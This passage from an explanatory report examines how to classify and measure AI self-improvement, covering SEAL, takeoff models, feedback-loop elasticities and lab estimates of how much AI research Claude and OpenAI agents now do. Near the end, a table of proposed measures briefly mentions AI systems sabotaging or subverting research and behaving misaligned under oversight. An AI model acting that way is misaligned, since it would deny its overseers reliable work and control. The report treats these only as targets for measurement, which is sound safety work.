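SEAL's inner loop trains a model on the passage, and its outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. After this training, accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. SEAL's self-edits also worked better as training material than text written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

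In another experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself for grid puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It could, for instance, rotate or flip the examples and set the learning rate. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop had trained it. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had picked these puzzles because the model could solve them with ideal settings.

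Gao and colleagues, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* all classify SEAL themselves. The classifications in the other two rows come from applying each survey's definitions.

| Scheme | Where SEAL belongs |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Evolution during a task, by training on examples |
| *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* | Model improvement through generated demonstrations |
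| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Training during use, as opposed to extra search or a new scaffold |
| Chen and colleagues | On the border between deployment and training, with a human on the loop |
| Wu and colleagues | A task gain and, in a narrow sense, an improved update procedure |

Gao and colleagues' category "during a task" describes the inner loop. They also mention the reinforcement learning in the outer loop, but the category doesn't cover it because that training happens before the task.

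"Generated demonstrations" is a more misleading label for SEAL. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes this category as one in which a model produces training examples without new outside observations, but SEAL needs a new passage to read and, while the outer loop runs, questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues contrast SEAL with methods in which a model judges its own work, and they regard learning from outside data as more powerful.

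Chen and colleagues deliberately place training during use in two categories, because it changes the weights but does so for a particular problem. The outer loop is ordinary training. The reward is automatic, but people choose the passages and check the results, so a human is on the loop.

The hardest question is whether SEAL has improved its update procedure. It gets better at writing self-edits, as the rise from 20% to 72.5% shows. But *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the data, the weights or the scaffold. SEAL's self-edits can supply only training data and settings, which a fixed training method then applies. SEAL has therefore learned to make better use of a human-designed update method. These scores also don't measure whether the model kept its other abilities, which Wu and colleagues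 treat as a separate criterion.

Classifying each loop separately resolves most of the disagreement. The inner loop changes the weights to store the content of a passage, while the outer loop changes them so that the model writes better self-edits. Only the outer loop is relevant to whether the system is getting better at improving itself.

### What the surveys leave out

All these surveys classify published methods. Revenue that pays for more computing has no obvious place in them, since it changes no component of an agent. Chips appear mainly in examples of other kinds of change. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, has found faster code for multiplying matrices, improved the scheduling of Google's data centres and simplified circuits in Google's AI chips. Chen and colleagues place it under the research process, and Gao and colleagues list it under prompts, tools and architecture. A forecaster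 could not tell from either label that AI has improved a chip, but would see this immediately if AlphaEvolve were classified by Forethought's three loops.

Unpublished work inside AI labs is a larger gap. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what the labs choose to publish, which hides the most advanced work in particular. They also suspect that cost affects how many papers each category has. A researcher needs only paid access to a model to study how it revises its answers. Training research needs GPUs, and research on automating AI research may need a lab's computing power. That could be one reason the research category has so few papers, even though it contains some of the most celebrated results.

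The surveys can also obscure how a single system changes over time. A lab's agent might improve its answers, then the tests that grade them, and then the way it plans experiments. Chen and colleagues' grid would put these improvements in three separate cells, without showing that one system made all three or that each made the next possible.

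## Trace the feedback loops and estimate their strength

A diagram of arrows and cycles, like the one Hanson described, can show the connections that the surveys leave out. Forecasters use arrows to join quantities, rather than types of tools as Hanson did. For example, an arrow from AI capability to chip efficiency means that more capable AI helps design more efficient chips. A forecaster who can also estimate the strength of each arrow as a number can calculate whether a loop will speed up progress or fade out.

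### Three takeoff models

A takeoff model simulates how quickly AI goes from doing some valuable work to doing nearly all of it. Its builders have to classify the channels first, because a channel left out of the model can't affect the forecast.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy contains an early and detailed example, the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson treats the effective compute in the largest training run as the product of three quantities:

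effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute grows sixfold in a year if software becomes twice as efficient, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, and spending doubles. AI can raise all three by doing part of the software research, doing part of the chip research, and increasing economic output, which pays for bigger training runs.

The simulation has one formula each for software research, chip research and the production of ordinary goods and services. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the inputs to each formula include capital, human labour, effective compute and a level of automation. The results for one period determine how much capital, compute and automation there is in the next.

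Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. In the simulation, crossing that gap took about 12 years when only people's growing investments drove progress, and about 5 years when AI also automated research and other work. The seven-year difference is the combined effect of all the AI channels under Davidson's 2023 assumptions.

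Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives the wider economy a more central place. One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, through spending on chips, chip factories, data centres and research. Another determines which tasks AI can do with that compute and how many "digital workers" are available for each. The last part combines human and AI labour with capital to produce economic output. Some of that output is reinvested in AI, so the main feedback loop runs through the investment budget.

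The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on work inside a leading AI company. The August 2026 version of its model separates coding from "research taste", the judgment needed to choose good experiments. A central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate its arrival date in three ways, based on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue.

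The August version also simulates the training run, so a new algorithm no longer improves the AI as soon as someone discovers it. This change slowed takeoff somewhat.

| | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI does some of the chip research | Investment pays for chips, factories and chip research | Growth in computing follows a projected trend |
| Spending | Grows with human investment and economic output | A planner chooses it | Part of the projected trend in computing |
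| Coding | Part of software research | Not separate | Separate |
| Research judgment | Part of software research | Not separate | Separate |
| Wider economy | AI raises output, which pays for computing | AI raises output, which pays for computing and research | Outside the model |
| Data | Outside the model | Outside the model | Improves in step with algorithms |

Money has different roles in these models. In *GATE*, higher output causes later AI progress because it pays for more investment. The AI Futures Project uses revenue as a sign of how capable AI has become. Two forecasters who say their models "include revenue" may therefore mean different channels.

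The forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust by hand for some feedback links that their model omits. Brendan Halstead thinks that AI-driven chip research would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely, so Halstead randomly assigned each simulated takeoff a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap. Eli Lifland guesses that modeling data separately would push the dates back a little. When comparing the group's forecasts with another model's, it helps to check whether the numbers include these adjustments.

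None of the three models has a separate variable for data, so if all three gave the same date, that would not be evidence that a data shortage won't matter.

### When a loop speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues use a series of small diagrams to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They label each arrow with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If having 1% more researchers would lead to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

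Elasticities multiply along a path. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 1.2% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.5% faster. The path then has a strength of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The condition for acceleration comes from asking what happens when algorithms get slightly better. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *I* the amount by which it improves each year, so that the growth rate is *I*/*A*. If *A* rises by 1%, *I* has to rise by more than 1%, or the growth rate won't go up. *A* affects *I* by two routes:

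- Self-feedback: earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, even if people do all the research.
- The core loop: better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster.

Adding the two effects gives the condition, where *C* is AI capability and ε<sub>*I*,*A*</sub> means the elasticity of *I* to *A*:

ε<sub>*I*,*A*</sub> + ε<sub>*I*,*C*</sub> × ε<sub>*C*,*A*</sub> > 1

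Efficiency grows exponentially if the total is exactly 1, while below 1 it keeps improving but the growth rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining because human labour and training compute stay fixed throughout.

Suppose self-feedback has a strength of 0.5 and the core loop a strength of 0.6:

| Loops counted | Total strength | Growth rate after efficiency doubles |
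|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback only | 0.5 | 29% lower |
| Core loop only | 0.6 | 24% lower |
| Both | 1.1 | 7% higher |

The two loops produce acceleration only in combination. Even a complete list of the channels in which AI does some work would leave out self-feedback, which doesn't depend on AI. An analyst who added up only those channels would get a total of 0.6 and wrongly predict a slowdown.

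Passing the test by a small margin doesn't make progress explosive in any practical sense. With a total of 1.1, efficiency would have to improve about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubled.

### Shortages that weaken a loop

Elasticities can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues add three more inputs to their diagram: the compute that labs use for experiments, the compute that runs AI researchers, and data. None of these adds a loop while its supply is fixed, so the condition stays the same, but a shortage of any of them could weaken the core loop.

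Suppose AI agents start to propose ten times as many experiments while a lab's chips can still run only 100 a week. The lab can choose a better 100, but most of the new ideas go untested, so the next improvement in the agents will probably help less. This would be a serious limit for a real lab. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%.

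How much a shortage of computing matters depends on whether labs can replace experiments with more thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this. Researchers can make up for scarce computing fairly easily in its baseline model, but not in its "frontier experiments" model, which accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs.

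Whitfill and Wu argue that an intelligence explosion requires research labor to substitute easily for computing power. Their two models support opposite conclusions because they differ on how large an experiment must be to be useful. A fixed stock of chips is a modest obstacle if researchers can learn enough from small models, but it could stop the feedback loop if they need to test ideas at close to full size.

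### Growth spurts

AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others. Suppose training consists of two steps, writing practice problems and updating the weights, and that the computing costs of the steps add up. If *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two steps, overall efficiency *A* is given by:

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

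Now suppose AI can improve only the second step. With *A*<sub>1</sub> fixed at 1, the results are:

| *A*<sub>2</sub> | Overall efficiency *A* | Gain in *A* from a further 1% improvement in *A*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

The first doubling of *A*<sub>2</sub> makes training a third more efficient. After a hundredfold improvement in *A*<sub>2</sub>, almost all the remaining cost is in the step that AI can't improve. Overall efficiency can never exceed twice its starting level.

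This can reverse the result of the earlier example. An analyst with a single category for algorithms would add 0.5 and 0.6, get 1.1 and predict acceleration. Suppose a second analyst divides algorithms into the two steps and applies the same strengths to *A*<sub>2</sub> alone. If *p* is the share of each gain in *A*<sub>2</sub> that reaches *A*, the condition becomes:

0.5 + 0.6*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1

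The core loop is weaker because only part of each gain gets through, and the last term accounts for the shrinking of that part. When *A*<sub>2</sub> is a hundredth of *A*<sub>1</sub>, *p* is 0.99 and the total is 1.08, so progress accelerates. By the time *A*<sub>2</sub> reaches a tenth of *A*<sub>1</sub>, *p* has fallen to 0.91 and the total to 0.95, so the acceleration has already ended, even though the second step is still much less efficient than the first.

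Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a component is close to its natural limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. The spurt could resume if AI learned to improve whatever was holding progress back.

AI will probably give the biggest boost where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run. Finding a better architecture is harder to check, so it may come to limit everything else. An analyst trying to identify a period of rapid growth should therefore divide algorithms by how easily AI can improve them. The usual division into architecture, training algorithms and post-training may put easy and hard steps in the same category.

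Some evidence suggests that agents quickly run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment, published in July 2026, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work on the same problem cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This evidence covers one task and a single agent run, so it shows that the pattern can occur but not how common it is.

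### Narrow and broad capabilities

So far, capability has been a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which AI needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which it needs to raise economic output. Only narrow capability is part of the core loop.

AI could therefore get rapidly better at optimising training code while making slow progress at tasks like running a hospital. Algorithmic efficiency would meet the condition for acceleration, but the wider economy might barely change. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep improving AI's performance at those other tasks. If the tasks require data that nobody has collected, each improvement in algorithms may help less than the one before.

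Cunningham and colleagues say the clean division is a strong simplification. An acceleration might cover mathematics and most programming as well as AI research, because results in all three are fairly easy to check. Narrow progress could also spill over. For instance, a system built to score well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in the hospital too.

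Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. A model with only one number treats these as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

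In the same comparison, a lab that makes its AI researchers ten times cheaper to run has gained more students, but it may still have nobody who can do Radford's work. In a model based on effective compute, the cheaper researchers and a more talented one could show up as the same gain. An analyst should therefore record whether a channel extends the range of tasks AI can do or only increases output on tasks it can already do.

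Lower running costs can also form their own loop, because they make it possible to run more AI researchers, who can look for further savings. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total above the threshold when the core loop falls short. In the NanoGPT experiment, extra agents soon stopped finding much, which suggests that this cost loop is currently weak.

### Loops through the economy

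The models described so far hold the supply of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues then add an arrow from AI capability to economic output, and arrows from output to data and to each kind of compute. More training compute and data raise capability directly. More compute for experiments and for AI researchers speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

With these arrows, the condition becomes a sum of three parts:

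core loop ÷ (1 − self-feedback) + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

The division in the first part comes from rearranging the original condition. With strengths of 0.5 for self-feedback and 0.6 for the core loop, it gives 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, which passes, as 1.1 did before. If the core loop is only 0.4, the first part is 0.8, and progress slows when the economy isn't included. If each economic loop adds 0.2, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

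An analyst who studies only software would reach a different verdict about this case from one who tracks investment, even if they agreed on all the facts. The verdicts also cover different periods, because a company can use a better algorithm in its next training run but may need years to build a data centre.

Economic output in this model can mean either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop is already operating at the company level. But the loop can be weak worldwide even when it is strong for one company, since that company may only be outbidding its rivals for chips.

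Davidson and colleagues simulated a wider set of these loops in their 2026 paper on innovation networks. In one simulation, AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible in a real economy, so the result means the model stops applying after a period of very fast growth.

Their column in World Commerce Review, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explains that the simple version of their model assumes slow growth in the tasks only humans can do never holds back total output. If such tasks do hold it back, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and growth trails off. They show that AI can overcome this if it learns new tasks fast enough. They also say that explosive growth could take many decades to become visible if the loops are only just strong enough.

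### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used real data to estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating by itself. They left out the economic loops, partly because those loops are slower. Their calculation also combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. Acceleration then requires the product of three numbers to be more than 1:

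return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in algorithmic efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in research effort. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency was growing about threefold a year. Staff numbers and experimental compute were each growing roughly threefold a year as well, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

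They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Training a model with ten times as much compute adds about 15 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assumed that making algorithms ten times as efficient would have the same effect.

They had almost no evidence for the remaining number, the effect of capability on research effort, so they worked out how large it would have to be. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each one-point gain on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A point is a fairly small step. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gain takes about four weeks.

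A rough estimate of the actual effect is a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is equivalent to about 9% per point, because 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4.

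If each ECI point raises research effort by 9%, the loop has a strength of a little under 0.6. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, and so raises research effort by a little under 50%. Research effort would have to double to keep progress at the same rate, so more people or chips have to supply the rest.

### How far to trust the comparison

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's economists, describe the calibration in a note for METR as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". The 15% threshold depends heavily on the two growth rates in the return to research. Replacing them with other plausible values, and keeping the elasticity of 6.5, gives quite different results:

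| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 3× | 13% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 23% |

An estimate of 9% is too low in three of these cases but high enough in the fourth. The tenfold rate is Epoch AI's newer best guess, which counts better data and post-training as software. Changing what counts as software can therefore change whether 9% is enough. To be consistent, an analyst who uses this rate should also count spending on data as research effort, which could raise the threshold again.

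Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of their total research spending goes to these agents, so Cunningham and colleagues couldn't properly account for this growth.

The method works best when progress is steady. If AI progress has begun to accelerate, the ratio of the two growth rates no longer reliably measures the return to research. The elasticity of 6.5 may also be too high for a fixed stock of chips, because some better algorithms help only when training runs get bigger. A lower elasticity would raise the required gain.

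The 9% also has problems. It relies on engineers' opinions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and the detail of its questions. METR's earlier research also found that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

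Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as much code in 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that, in one standard economic model, this would raise researchers' total output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, if coding had taken half of their time and the new code was as good as the old. Using 2.8 instead of 4 lowers the estimate from 9% to about 7% per point.

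Research effort also rises less than proportionally with researchers' speed, because experiments need chips too. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to research effort, making researchers four times faster only doubles it, a gain of about 4% per point.

The current figure could well be higher than 9%, however, because the estimate is an average over 16 points and AI may have helped much more towards the end. For example, if productivity rose from 1 to 1.25 over the first eight points and from 1.25 to 4 over the last eight, the gain would be about 3% a point in the first half and 16% in the second. The average would still be 9%, even though the loop had recently passed the threshold.

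Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of each ECI point has been increasing, and later evidence supports them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses a METR investigation that found Anthropic's AI progress running at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and conclude that each ECI point must have been adding more to research than the one before.

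Their own model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, the probability in even the most aggressive version was under 4% that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. A model can include the right feedback loop and still have badly wrong estimates of its strength.

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

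1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If computing grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two count equally, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months, the necessary increase might be about ten times.

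Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Its agreement with the estimate from a simple formula is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for either figure because the formula is so simple and the staff figure is self-reported.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1. AI companies were adding staff and chips during the same period, but the test holds both fixed. A loop with a strength of 0.9 could speed up progress when AI first became useful for research, and the extra speed would then fade. To tell the difference, an analyst would need to know how research effort responds to each further gain in capability.

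Outsiders can't check much of the best available evidence on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

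### Who controls each arrow

Even with perfect data, measuring capability with one or two numbers would hide important differences. A model could gain a point on the ECI by getting better at mathematics problems or at finding faults in training code. The second improvement would probably help AI research more, but a calculation based on the ECI would count them equally. A figure such as 9% per point is therefore an average over different kinds of progress, and may not hold for the next point.

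These models also contain very little about who makes the decisions. In *GATE*, a single benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. This makes the model easier to solve, but it leaves out rival companies and any government that wants to slow one of them down. The forecasts from the AI Futures Project assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, although in practice every loop depends on people who could interrupt it.

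The arrow from AI capability to research effort depends on a company's managers, who decide how many chips to give AI systems that do research and how much freedom those systems have. The arrow from revenue to computing depends on investors as well as customers, because AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment. Investors could withdraw while the technology is still improving, or keep funding it after it stalls.

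Local governments and residents also have some control. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A diagram would show this only as a weaker arrow from money to computing. To use the diagram, a regulator would need to label that arrow with the name of the council that grants the permit, the utility that supplies the power or the company that places the order.

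## Work out how much of the research AI does

AI companies mostly divide their research by stage and by how much of each stage they hand over to AI. The managers who allocate chips to AI researchers seldom sort the work by algorithms, chips and data. The companies' figures can be hard to compare, because "AI did it" could mean that AI typed the code, worked out the method or chose the problem.

### Tasks, methods and goals

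Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, divides model development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). Within each, it distinguishes three degrees of delegation, based on how Anthropic's employees get more open-ended work as they gain experience.

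| What the worker decides | Example | Claude in mid-2026, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond how to carry out a set task | Fix a broken export button | Matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment |
| The method | Find out why the network slows down under heavy load | Can take a vaguely described engineering problem and work out how to solve it |
| The goal | Decide what the team should build next quarter | Still far behind people in both engineering and research |

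Anthropic also describes a sequence of stages. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Chatbots then produced short snippets, which people copied into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files, and by mid-2026 agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX", agents would build and train models themselves.

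The sequence mostly follows the products people were using, so it matches the degrees of delegation poorly. An agent that works alone for ten hours may still be doing a task that someone else set. The last stage is also a much bigger step than the earlier ones, because an AI that designs its own successor has to choose goals.

### Evidence for each degree of delegation

The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Company leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts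 and experimental code.

AI's share of code can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 640. Claude's share is 80%, but the engineer wrote the other 160 lines, which is more than they wrote before. The share also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

Success rates are better evidence of whether AI can choose a method. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the problem to a single debugging setting. Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days. However, a Claude model classifies which sessions are successes, and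 the rate can shift when people give Claude different work.

Anthropic measures research on a set task by giving each new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

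Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all started from the same code. The human figure is weaker evidence, because it shows how far a person gets in a working day, not how far people would get with more time. Agents also have much more trouble finding large gains in code that people have already worked on for a long time. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, for example, the easy improvements soon ran out.

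In another project, agents also chose the method. Anthropic asked them to investigate whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of a gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in a week. Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans' result would be about 64.6 and the agents' would be 79.4.

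The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also worked about ten times as long as the human side, two people who put in about 80 hours over a week. A known floor and ceiling made progress unusually easy to measure. The project is good evidence that Claude can choose methods when someone supplies a clear score, but little evidence of whether it could have picked the problem.

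Anthropic's closest test of research judgment used real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude's help. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

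These were all moments when the human had chosen badly, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgment. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and there the models beat the researcher only about 20% of the time. If one moment in ten were a detour and the rest were like those 127, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. With only 129 cases, chance could shift each of the two main figures by about eight points in either direction. The test also covers only the choice of the next step in an investigation, which is a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

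### How Anthropic judged that Claude "led" 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic moved from separate tests to an overall estimate. It found that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measurements, along with how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, the company made the estimate as follows:

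1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

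At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and people only supervise. Anthropic describes this level as AI "leading" the work. None of the measured work had reached AL5, but more than 90% was at the collaboration level or higher.

At least 64% of the work therefore fell between collaboration and leadership, so the result depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between the two. If a more generous judge had moved a quarter of this work up to AL4, the headline figure would have been about 42%. The rapid rise since February could also partly reflect many tasks crossing the line at once after a fairly modest improvement in Claude. That change would still be real, but smaller than a jump from 1% to 26% suggests.

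A person can also choose the goal of work that Claude leads, since AL4 begins with a prompt. Under Anthropic's June scheme, the 26% is mostly evidence that Claude chooses methods. An analyst comparing the figure with another company's would also need to know how each company weights its tasks, because a share of all tasks can differ greatly from a share of all working hours.

### From research intern to researcher

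OpenAI has organised its roadmap around two research roles for AI. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached the intern goal and was making strong progress towards the researcher. It defines an intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

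In Anthropic's terms, the intern carries out assigned tasks and the researcher chooses goals, so OpenAI would have to make a lot of progress in the 18 months between the two dates. The 2028 goal still doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, because the researcher would work under human supervision.

OpenAI's evidence for its progress is mostly about how much it uses AI. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher would reach 3.1 by running four agents for a little over six hours. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday, although Kahn describes the figure as three days of research output.

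OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by the six phases in a taxonomy from Epoch AI:

- Decide what to work on and where to put resources
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build code and datasets
- Run training, tests and hardware
- Analyse results
- Communicate findings and decisions

In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This measure probably understates the importance of planning, because a decision to cancel an experiment takes a few words, while the code to run it may take thousands of lines.

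Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction. The milestone depends heavily on that allowance, since a system that needed no direction would be a far greater achievement.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises further data that OpenAI released in November. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, the programs that run finished models. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. An average across these tasks would describe none of them well, so a classification should name the task along with the percentage.

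Google DeepMind's public statements are much less specific. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", and its parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites both. Neither statement divides research into stages, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. The code figure covers all of Google, including a lot of software unrelated to AI research, so it can't show that Google's AI research is less automated than Anthropic's.

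### Measures that avoid a single percentage

Chan and Padarath's group propose 14 measures because they think none can track automation and its effects alone.

| Source of evidence | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's results on research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; whether oversight catches planted sabotage; misaligned behaviour; yearly gains in compute efficiency |
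| Surveys | How much staff use AI and how much faster they think it makes them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work at each level of oversight; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| The organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of compute among activities; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

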